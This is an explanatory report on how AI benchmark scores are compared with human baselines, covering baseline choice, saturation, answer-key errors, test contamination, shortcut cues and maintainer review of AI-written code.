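| GPQA Diamond | Expert validators with or pursuing PhDs | Questions selected partly because experts had answered them correctly | 81.2% | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| MMMU | 90 college seniors; the AI Index uses the best score | 30 questions each; textbooks allowed | 88.6% | Yue and colleagues |

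### How the baseline moves the crossing date

On MMLU, the choice of human baseline moves the crossing by more than three years. In the paper that introduced the test in September 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and another model, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9%, both already above the crowdworkers' 34.5%. With that baseline, a chart on the gap scale would have no points below the human line. No model passed the expert estimate of 89.8% until December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0%.

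By 2020, systems answered questions on these 57 subjects more accurately than people without special training who were paid to answer them. By the end of 2023, one system had roughly matched the estimate for top candidates in every subject, a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. The second crossing is less certain because its margin was 0.2 points and part of the baseline is a guess.

The choice of human baseline matters much less on GPQA Diamond, where scores rose so fast that even a large error in the baseline moves the crossing date by only a few months. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in November 2023. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass the 81.2% baseline, scoring 87.7% in late 2024. With the 69.7% baseline that OpenAI measured, the crossing came about three months earlier, with o1. The 65% and 74% figures are for the full question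 set and don't apply directly to Diamond, but any baseline between 39% and 87.7% gives a crossing date within the same span of a little over a year.

ImageNet progress was slower, and its two annotators give crossing dates more than a year apart. The best 2013 entry trained only on the competition's own data had an error rate of 11.7%, just better than the second annotator's 12.0%. The first published result to beat 5.1% came in February 2015, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, credits ResNet, which won that year's competition with 3.57%.)

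The ImageNet paper also gives an "optimistic" human error rate of 2.4%, which counts an image as correct if either annotator got it right. The textbook lists the winning error rate in 2017 as 2.25%, so by this standard the crossing came another two years later. These comparisons are approximate because each human figure comes from a different, fairly small sample of images.

The MMMU line on the AI Index chart depends just as much on which human score is used. By February 2026, the leading model had scored 88.2%, slightly below the best students' 88.6%. But systems had passed the medium score of 82.6% by November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which scored 83.2%.

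### Audits of human baselines

Tedeschi and colleagues examined the human baselines after systems had passed people on six of eight popular language benchmarks. They studied SuperGLUE and SQuAD in detail, comparing how the original researchers tested people and systems. On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions given to systems. The sample was 21.4% of the test for WiC and about 3% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A random sample doesn't favor either side, but a score from 100 questions can easily be several points too high or too low.

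They also found mistakes in the answer keys. One question in a task called MultiRC, about what changes the motion of an object, lists "Mass of the object" as a correct answer and "The object's mass" as an incorrect one. A careful person loses a point there, but a system may have learned patterns in the training data that happen to predict the key. People scored 81.8 on MultiRC and the best system scored 89.6, and some of this gap may reflect errors in the key.

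Tedeschi and colleagues recommend training and paying people properly, publishing each person's answers, and stating who took part and how the researchers combined their answers. They found no real evidence at the time that AI systems had superhuman language ability, but acknowledged that without a fair test they couldn't claim people were still better. Their audit casts doubt on particular comparisons from before mid-2023 and doesn't measure how far newer systems have come.

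Two years later, Wei and colleagues (2025) published a broader review, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and applied it to 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about differences between people and AI.

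Image benchmarks also often lack a well-documented human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of questions about images. Of these, 52 included no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for its annotators. Kang and colleagues note that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell.

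They then measured how much the missing details matter. In the main part of the study, 120 people answered two-choice questions from ten image benchmarks under four conditions. Participants got 66.9% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterward, and 81.0% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than people did in the first condition, but only six scored higher than people did in the second.

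No benchmark maker would use an 80-millisecond glimpse as the standard for human ability, so the drop from 13 models to six exaggerates the problem in practice. Comparing the two conditions without a time limit is fairer. Reading the question before seeing the image, as well as after it, raised accuracy by 5.2 points, which is more than the margin of several famous crossings. Restoring the original options, up to five per question, had an even larger effect, lowering human accuracy by 16 to 21 points on a subset of questions.

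Published baselines can also be too high for a given test setup. On V*, which tests how well people or models find small details in large images, published human accuracy is 98.95%, but participants in the new study reached 60.6% in their best condition. They saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been impossible to make out. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, setting no time limit, and either allowing zoom or stating that the display limited the human score.

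Some reporting standards now cover human baselines. *BetterBench* gives a benchmark full marks on this criterion only if its developers state the human score and explain how they obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, also calls for a description of any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, STREAM requires developers to explain why and offer another way to interpret the result. The baseline for SWE-bench Verified in the AI Index chart is undocumented, a gap that either standard would expose.

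Even with better documentation, researchers still have to choose which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The human line would then mean the same thing on every benchmark, but it would be very low on specialist tests such as GPQA, where skilled people from other fields score only nine points above guessing. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that a claim of human-level performance depends on both the benchmark and the people sampled, and argues for scales based on the whole range of human results.

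A human baseline can also include help from AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build working AI agents, compares its systems with two people per task under a flexible four-hour limit. The participants could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, which is realistic for such work today. The AI system trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks. But because the baseline measures a person working with an AI model, passing it is quite different from passing the ImageNet line, which came from a lone annotator.

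### Where another baseline would change little

One reply to these criticisms is that systems are now so far ahead on many tests that no plausible human baseline would reverse the result. A reader can check this by comparing a system's lead with the spread of published human scores.

The reply holds for GPQA Diamond. The top score of 93.0% is 23 points above the score of the experts OpenAI recruited and about 12 points above the highest published expert figure, which was already raised by how the questions were selected. It also holds for MMLU when the comparison is with people who have no special training, since 90.0% is more than twice their score. On ImageNet, the winning error rate in 2017 was less than half that of the better annotator. But it was only about 0.15 percentage points below the optimistic human error rate of 2.4%, which counts an answer as correct if either of two people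 got it right.

Whether AI has crossed the human line on MATH depends on who takes the test and how much time they have. By 2023 the best system was well ahead of the average student in the original sample. But a strong mathematician with unlimited time could score close to 100%, and a system could then do no better than tie. Competitions offer a firmer comparison because the contestants provide the baseline. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the 4.5-hour time limit.

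The reply fails for several well-known crossings. Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was 0.1 percentage points, and IBM's measurement of human performance reversed it within months. The first GLUE crossing might not have happened if the workers who set the human baseline had been better trained. On SuperGLUE, the leading systems in the 2023 audit were still behind people on four of the ten tasks. Gemini Ultra's lead over the MMLU expert estimate was smaller than any reasonable margin of error for that estimate.

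On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, people got 90.1% right and the best model 50.6% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Different participants or a stricter time limit might have moved the human score by several points, but people would still have been far ahead.

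## How to read the speed of the rise and the flat end

AI systems took about 18 years to reach the human line on MNIST and about one year on GLUE. Newer lines on the chart are generally steeper than older ones, and many readers conclude that AI progress is accelerating. By 2023, according to Contextual AI, prominent scientists and publications were using the figure to argue this. That conclusion is right for recent years, but the steepness of the lines is weak evidence for it. Tests that none of the charts include provide better evidence.

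### What the slope measures

On the gap scale, every line starts at −1 and meets the human line at 0, so it climbs exactly one unit. If systems take T years to cross, the line's average slope is

1 / T

The line rises about 0.06 units a year for MNIST, 0.17 for ImageNet and 1 for GLUE. A steep line means only that systems reached the human line quickly. It doesn't show how many raw points they gained, because the scale divides those out.

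On the ratio scale, the slope also depends on how high the line begins. A line that starts at S% of the human score has an average slope of

(100 − S) / T

As a percentage of the human score, MATH starts at about 8% and SuperGLUE at about 80%. If systems had taken two years to reach the human line on both, the MATH line would rise by 46 points a year and the SuperGLUE line by 10. On the gap scale, where the distance from the starting score to the human line is one unit, both would rise by half a unit a year. In raw scores, systems would have gained about 42 points a year on MATH and nine on SuperGLUE.

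The date of the first point affects how steep a line looks on both scales. The Switchboard line begins about six years after the test came out, so it looks steeper than it should.

### Why a recent line can be steep

Systems pass the human score quickly on some tests because they were already close to it when the test came out. Suppose systems gain 10 points a year on every test. They take six years to reach the human score on a test where they start 60 points below it, and one year where they start 10 points below. If the second test is newer, the chart seems to show progress speeding up sixfold, even though the rate stayed the same. Systems started only 18.3 points below people on SuperGLUE, which explains part of the steepness of its line. It doesn't explain the quick rise on MATH, where they started 83.1 points below.

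The end of the data has a similar effect. Our World in Data's series stops in 2023, so MNIST had 25 years to cross the human line and MMLU, published in 2020, had three. Any test from 2020 that crosses on this chart did so within three years. A test that takes longer appears as an unfinished line, as BIG-Bench Hard does. A fair comparison would include all the tests published in a given year, even the unsolved ones, and measure the share that had crossed the human line three years later.

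Such a comparison is hard to make because most tests have few recorded results. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language, using results from Papers with Code. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, so nearly half would have at most two dates to plot on a chart. Researchers also concentrate on a few popular tests. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others together. The famous tests on the chart therefore got far more attempts than a typical test, which probably shortened the time they took to cross the human line.

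Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 score histories by shape, each with at least five record results over at least a year. They found 460 that grew fairly steadily, 378 that rose early and then flattened, and 241 that stayed nearly flat for a long time before a sudden jump. In these data, which end in mid-2022, a quick climb to the top was only one of several common patterns.

The AI Index team also chooses among tests after seeing the results. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the report's steering committee, said the team had analyzed some 50 benchmarks and published results for over 20, leaving some out because they showed minimal progress. Many tests had little room left for higher scores by then, but leaving out flat lines still makes the published ones look more typical than they are.

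The latest AI Index chart also leaves out areas of slow progress. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition from Stanford HAI, but its human-line chart includes neither a household robotics test nor ClockBench. It also omits Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions on which leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year, so not every omission makes AI look better.

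The move from specially trained systems to general models also affects the slope. A general model can take a new test on the day it comes out, which should shorten the time to crossing, but it lacks the advantage of special training. If the move slightly flattened the curves overall, as Contextual AI judged, it can't explain why they became steeper and may have hidden some of the speed-up.

### Evidence that the speed-up is real

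A more convincing test of acceleration would follow one kind of task over several years, starting from a low score. The ARC-AGI series comes close to this. François Chollet devised its first version, in which a system sees a few examples of a visual transformation and has to work out the rule. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the series, reports record scores only on unpublished tasks.

Progress was slow at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, compares older and newer systems on both versions. The winning program from the 2020 competition solved 17.0% of the tasks in the first version, and the 2024 competition entry solved 56.0%, a gain of about 10 points a year. On the harder second version, the same two programs scored 1.6% and 2.5%.

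OpenAI's o3 did little better on the second version, scoring 3.0% in May 2025. The paper treats scores below 5% as noise, so systems started from practically nothing. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. The organization's running table of scores, *Results*, lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Scores rose by more than 90 points in 18 months on this harder version, after rising about 10 points a year on the original test.

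The definition of human performance changes the crossing date but not the speed of the rise. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten people from the general public tried each task, and at least two solved it. By that standard, people can solve 100% of the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra is still 4.2 points short. But according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), roughly 75% of individual participants solved each task. With 75% as the baseline, systems had crossed the human line by June 2026 at the latest, just over a year after o3's result.

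The rise also isn't limited to the biggest companies' models. ARC Prize runs a competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an openly available Chinese model. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours.

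The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game and leading AI systems scored below 1%. Scores depend on whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

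Scores on this version are easy to misread because models take it under two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the adapted setup, software suited to the developer's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions.

| Date in 2026 | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading systems | Below 1% | – |
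| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, the 100% comes from ARC Prize's table, and the 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Part of the apparent leap comes from a difference in setup. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old material tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Many outlets then reported a jump from 7.8% to 99.9% between that model and GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% comes from the standard setup and the 99.9% from the adapted one, and that TNW's own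 launch coverage had made the same comparison without a caveat.

The rise is still very fast when we compare only scores from the same setup. On the standard setup, the best score went from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to solve the games.

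Several of the objections to the older lines don't apply to these results. Systems began near zero on both tests, so the quick rise can't come from a small starting gap. ARC Prize published the tests while systems were failing them and kept reporting scores, which limits the risk that the tests were chosen because scores had risen quickly. Unpublished tasks make it unlikely that systems had memorized the answers, although developers can train on similar public puzzles. Progress on abstract puzzles was clearly faster in 2025 and 2026 than in the years before, but the series covers only this narrow kind of problem, and progress in household robotics would look much slower.

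### What a flat line can mean

The best score on a benchmark can keep rising after it crosses the human line, until it reaches the test's ceiling. In 2022, the best system on the image-question test VQA scored 84.3%, compared with about 80% for people, and was still nearly 16 points short of a perfect score. A test can stop being useful before scores reach the ceiling if the differences between the best systems are smaller than the noise in their scores.

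The first version of ARC-AGI has probably reached all three points. Two people who took its private tasks scored 97% and 98%. In ARC Prize's table, ten entries from 2026 have the same score, 98.5%. The test no longer separates them, and the tie suggests that the few remaining tasks are unusually hard or flawed.

Systems can also be impossible to tell apart near the bottom of the scale. In May 2025, the four best systems on ARC-AGI-2 scored between 2.4% and 3.0%, all within the range the paper treated as noise. Scores rose within months, so the flat line was not a lasting limit.

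Ott and colleagues list three causes of a long halt: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or the test has reached its ceiling. The line looks the same in each case, so it helps to check whether new results are still arriving. If nobody has submitted one for years, the flat line is evidence only that researchers have lost interest. Small gains despite continued effort suggest a ceiling. On ImageNet, new results kept arriving, but the best accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, from 91%, according to Stanford HAI. (That figure appears to allow one guess per picture, while the human baseline allows five.)

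### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic count so far. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, the paper uses the term stagnation. The definition does not use human baselines, because these are often missing or inconsistent and models can still differ after surpassing human performance.

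They studied 60 text benchmarks between one month and nine and a half years old. To find tests that developers use, they searched 61 reports from major AI companies and found 190 benchmarks. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and current leaderboards, then added widely cited tests and others that filled gaps in the sample.

For each benchmark, they compared the best model's score with the fifth-best:

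R = (best − fifth) / expected noise in the difference

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those were very high (0.9 or more).

The share of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how the noise is calculated. Test sizes range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the size to keep the largest tests from dominating. A test with 10,000 questions then counts as if it had 100. If the best model scores 95% on it and the fifth 93.5%, the index is about 0.81, which is high. With all 10,000 questions counted, the same gap is more than four times the expected noise, and the index is practically zero. When they used the full sizes across their sample, only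 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking tests by saturation than for stating that half of them are saturated.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so models clustered at low scores can get as high an index as models clustered at high ones. The low ARC-AGI-2 scores of May 2025, for example, would have received a very high index.

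Several common protections made no clear difference:

- Private test sets were about as saturated as public ones. There were only four private tests in the sample, however, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.
- Tests with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice and similar tests.
- Whether a test generated its questions from templates had no significant effect.
- Tests in several languages looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average, which largely explains the difference.

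Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, because more questions reduce noise, which lowers the index for the same scores. Using a larger test is still good advice, because it can detect smaller differences. Benchmarks curated by experts were also less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

Age had a modest effect. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analyzed all the factors together. The high share among young benchmarks is more surprising, because it means many benchmarks lose much of their value within two years.

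Saturation can be good news. If the best models all score near the ceiling of a sound test, they may have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues contrast this with tests whose scores bunch together because the measurement is too coarse. To tell the two apart, a reader needs some idea of where the ceiling is, which depends on how many questions are faulty.

### The "42% error rate"

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index warns of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations" and gives the share of invalid questions as 2% for MMLU's math questions and 42% for GSM8K. If 42% of the answers in GSM8K's key were wrong, a perfect system would score only about 58%, and the high scores on the chart would make no sense.

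The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for suspicious questions in nine benchmarks by comparing the answers of many models. On a sound test of a single ability, a model that gets one question right should tend to do well on the others, so a question that strong models miss and weak models get right is suspicious. The researchers ranked the questions by how suspicious they looked, and reviewers checked the top 50 from each benchmark.

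The AI Index chart plots the share of these 50 questions that turned out to be faulty, a quantity called precision at 50. This measures how well the method finds bad questions. It isn't an error rate for the whole test, because the method picked these 50 as the most likely to be faulty.

The percentages also appear to be wrong. With 50 questions, each one counts for 2%, so every percentage must be even, but the AI Index chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. In the original figure, the numbers beside the bars are counts of faulty questions. Truong and colleagues report a maximum precision of 84%, or 42 out of 50. The AI Index therefore seems to have printed the counts as percentages, turning 42 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious into an error rate of 42%.

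The paper cites earlier work for a rate of about 5% across GSM8K as a whole, but it also uses that work's labels to count 88 faulty questions among 997, which is nearly 9%. The paper's own reviewer found 16 more. Stanford University's *Researchers work to squash 'fantastic bugs' hidden in AI benchmarks* (2025) misreports the same study as finding that 5% of thousands of benchmarks could have serious flaws. The study covered thousands of questions in nine benchmarks.

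A broader definition of error gives a higher rate. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, they judged about 30 invalid. About one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer in the key. The other 28 or so were grading failures, in which the automatic scorer could reject a correct answer because of its format. For one question, it accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". These failures depend on the scoring program, so the same benchmark can have a lower ceiling on one leaderboard than on another.

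Faulty questions can decide how the best systems rank, even when they make up only a few percent of a benchmark. On the original GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared. After researchers removed or corrected the faulty questions, it ranked second.

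## What beating people on one benchmark shows

Correcting a benchmark's answer key makes its scores more accurate but doesn't establish what they measure. A crossing shows that a system outscored the people in the human baseline on one set of questions, under one scoring rule. Many readers conclude that the system is better than people at the ability in the test's name, which assumes that the system worked out its answers instead of recalling them, that answering the questions requires that ability, and that skill on the test carries over to real work. Researchers have tested all three assumptions experimentally, and the results differ considerably between them.

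### What a test's name claims

Our World in Data says it labeled each benchmark after reviewing its primary focus. GLUE became "Language understanding" because it covers a variety of language tasks. HellaSwag became "Predictive reasoning" because a system has to predict how a described scene logically continues, which it does by picking one of several written endings. A reader who sees "Predictive reasoning" above the human line might think of forecasting an election or a machine failure, but HellaSwag has no such questions.

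"Speech recognition" is a better label for Switchboard. According to the explanation, the test also covers understanding speech, but its metric only counts wrong words, so a system could transcribe a conversation perfectly without being able to answer any questions about it.

In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) objected to the claim quoted in her title, which came from a headline in the journal Nature. She argued that surpassing people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as surpassing them at that ability. She calls such names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the makers of a dataset hope it tests.

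Mitchell gives four reasons why a high score can mislead. The system may have trained on the test questions (contamination), or on similar items whose patterns it reuses. It may rely on shortcuts, which are accidental cues that point to the right answer. Or the test may lack validity, meaning that its scores don't predict a system's real-world performance as they do a person's.

### Leaked questions

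The web text used to train a system may include the test questions and their answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text to which they had deliberately added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as those trained without the test problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the top of the scale.

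The researchers then changed only the wording of the problems in one version and only the numbers in another. Scores fell back to nearly zero in both. Making the models choose their words more randomly also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution.

The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. None of them could do competition mathematics, so they could answer only from memory. A current model that has seen a problem may also be able to solve it. The experiment therefore shows how high leaked questions can push a score, but not how much of any score on the chart came from leaks.

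In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) studied larger models on four benchmarks, three of which (GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU) are on Our World in Data's chart. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. On the original wording, models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test scored about 19 percentage points higher than the clean models they were built from.

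On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording made the endings harder to tell apart. Without clean models for comparison, a tester could easily mistake that drop for memorization.

Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models from around 2024 by both versions of the questions. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models. But leaked questions can raise every model's score without changing the ranking, and since the human line doesn't move, models can then cross it earlier.

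Newer models have certainly been trained on some of the problems used to test them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems, with up to 15 turns for each. All three reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

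GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had already learned about the parameter from a later release of the software.

According to *BenchChecker* (2026), contamination accounts for up to 11.8% of the leading submissions' scores on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on a related test, Multi-SWE-bench, whose submissions used older models. These are shares of the score, so removing 11.8% from a score of 75% leaves about 66%. In fact-checking, *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) reports that one Qwen model was 10.9 percentage points less accurate on claims it hadn't seen. Models also took fewer steps to explore the evidence for claims they had seen before.

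In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers hid an answer option and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess it. All three guessed correctly more often on existing tests than on newly written ones, which suggests they had seen some of the older questions.

None of these estimates applies directly to the famous crossings. But an effect a tenth as large as the one in fact-checking would have reversed Gemini Ultra's 0.2-point lead over the expert estimate on MMLU.

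### Practice on similar questions

Many benchmarks come with official practice questions. MATH has 7,500, alongside its 5,000 test problems. A system trained on thousands of problems of the same types may recognize a pattern and adapt a known solution, without the more general reasoning the test is supposed to require.

This is harder to detect than memorization. Two models in Xiao and Cheng's data were trained only on official practice questions. They did no better on the original test wording than on the paraphrases, so whatever they had learned also applied to reworded questions. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their contaminated models further on MATH's practice problems, then measured the probability the models gave to correct solutions of test problems with changed numbers. That probability rose in 14 of 17 comparisons, so some of the practice carried over to problems the models had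 never seen.

Neither result rules out pattern matching, because a solution template works just as well when someone rewords the problem or changes its numbers. A better test would use the same concept in an unfamiliar form, but there is much less evidence from such tests. Some older language scores did depend heavily on the number of training examples. BERT's GLUE score, for example, dropped when it was trained on fewer.

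### Shortcuts in the questions

One of Mitchell's examples is a system that learned to identify skin cancers in photographs. It used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. The system had never seen the test photographs, so a search for leaked test items would not have revealed this problem.

Language tests can also contain clues that help a program guess the answer without doing the intended task. In MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, a model is given a sentence and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never". In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a simple word-counting program that saw only the hypotheses got 54.3% right, compared with 33%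 for guessing.

They then removed all the nouns from the test and gave what was left to eight large language models. To compare the effect across tests, they calculated how much of each model's performance above chance remained:

R = 100 × (score on altered items − chance) / (score on original items − chance)

On MNLI, the seven models that answer without first writing out their reasoning kept between 36% and 70%. OLMo 3 32B still chose the right answer more than 70% of the time. In earlier studies, human readers found many such noun-free items difficult or impossible to label. On ANLI, a test whose writers tried to avoid these cues, the same models kept only 14% to 29%.

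Memorization could also explain why the models did so well on MNLI, since the test is old and widely available. To rule it out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used sentences that Wikipedia editors had written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for these sentences, some in MNLI's style and some without its known cues, and volunteers checked the labels.

Without the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their performance on the cue-free items. The models couldn't have memorized these items, so the extra performance must have come from how the items were written.

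The same models got 93% to 98% of the unaltered cue-free items right, so they can draw the inference without a shortcut, even though they can also exploit one. The new items were fairly easy, and in most cases a single volunteer checked the label, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between the two styles. A system that understands the sentences and one that spots telltale words get about the same score on MNLI, so a high score doesn't show which method a system is using, even when it can do both.

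Models can answer some reading-test questions from prior knowledge. On BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no biomedical questions with evidence passages, the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, probably because they already knew the facts. A chart that labeled these scores "reading comprehension" would largely be showing biomedical knowledge.

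Studies that alter questions can also mislead, because strange input can push a model toward a single answer. When nouns were removed from the questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this bias. A large drop in raw accuracy can therefore overstate how much a model depends on the missing words.

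### Questions written to fool a model

In 2021, the strongest evidence against the chart came from questions that people had written to make models fail. For ANLI, workers saw a passage and a target answer, then wrote a hypothesis they hoped a particular model would get wrong. Other people checked the successful attempts. The workers did this for three rounds, with stronger models in the second and third. Guessing scores about 33% on these questions, and Kiela and colleagues reported that the best systems, which could score above 90% on standard inference tests, did not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds.

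The contrast was real, but the way people collected the questions exaggerated it. In the later rounds, workers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts. A test built from those successes measures how a system does on its worst questions, and it is especially hard for systems similar to the one the workers fooled. Kiela and colleagues wanted this because a system in a critical role has to handle difficult cases. But the results don't show that the systems of 2021 got half of ordinary inferences wrong.

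By November 2026, the gap had mostly closed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report these accuracies on the unaltered tests:

| System | MNLI (standard) | ANLI (average of three rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |

RoBERTa belongs to the 2021 generation of models, and a larger version of it was tested on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only one of these systems that reasons before answering, did better on the questions written to fool models than on the standard ones. It was tested on only the first 400 items of each task, and its MNLI score may be low because it is unfamiliar with how that test labels answers. Still, its results don't show the pattern that critics pointed to in 2021.

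Small open models are further behind. In Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), *The ROI of Small Examples*, the best of six scored 66.8 on ANLI's third round, with performance averaged across the three possible answers. The best F1 was 68.5 on *Beat the AI*, a SQuAD-format reading test with questions people wrote to fool models. Both results needed dozens of worked examples in the prompt.

Some of the answers still marked wrong may not be mistakes. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites earlier findings that most "wrong" answers on inference tests were on questions where people also disagree. If that holds for ANLI, the highest achievable score is well below 100%, and a score in the high 70s is closer to the maximum than it looks.

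### When maintainers judge code that passed the tests

Even when a system solves every problem without contamination or shortcuts, a test can mislead if it leaves out part of the job it represents. The best measurement of that gap comes from software development. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public projects, and a solution counts as correct if the project's automated tests pass. In a real project, the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, also have to agree to merge it.

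In March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published a study that compared the two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the 500 problems. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its main analysis, METR counted a change as rejected if it had failed the automated tests.

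The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already merged. They weren't told who had written which change. They accepted 68% of the human changes, so even good work often fails a second review. METR used that figure as its reference, so an AI system with 34% of its changes accepted would count as reaching 50% of the human standard.

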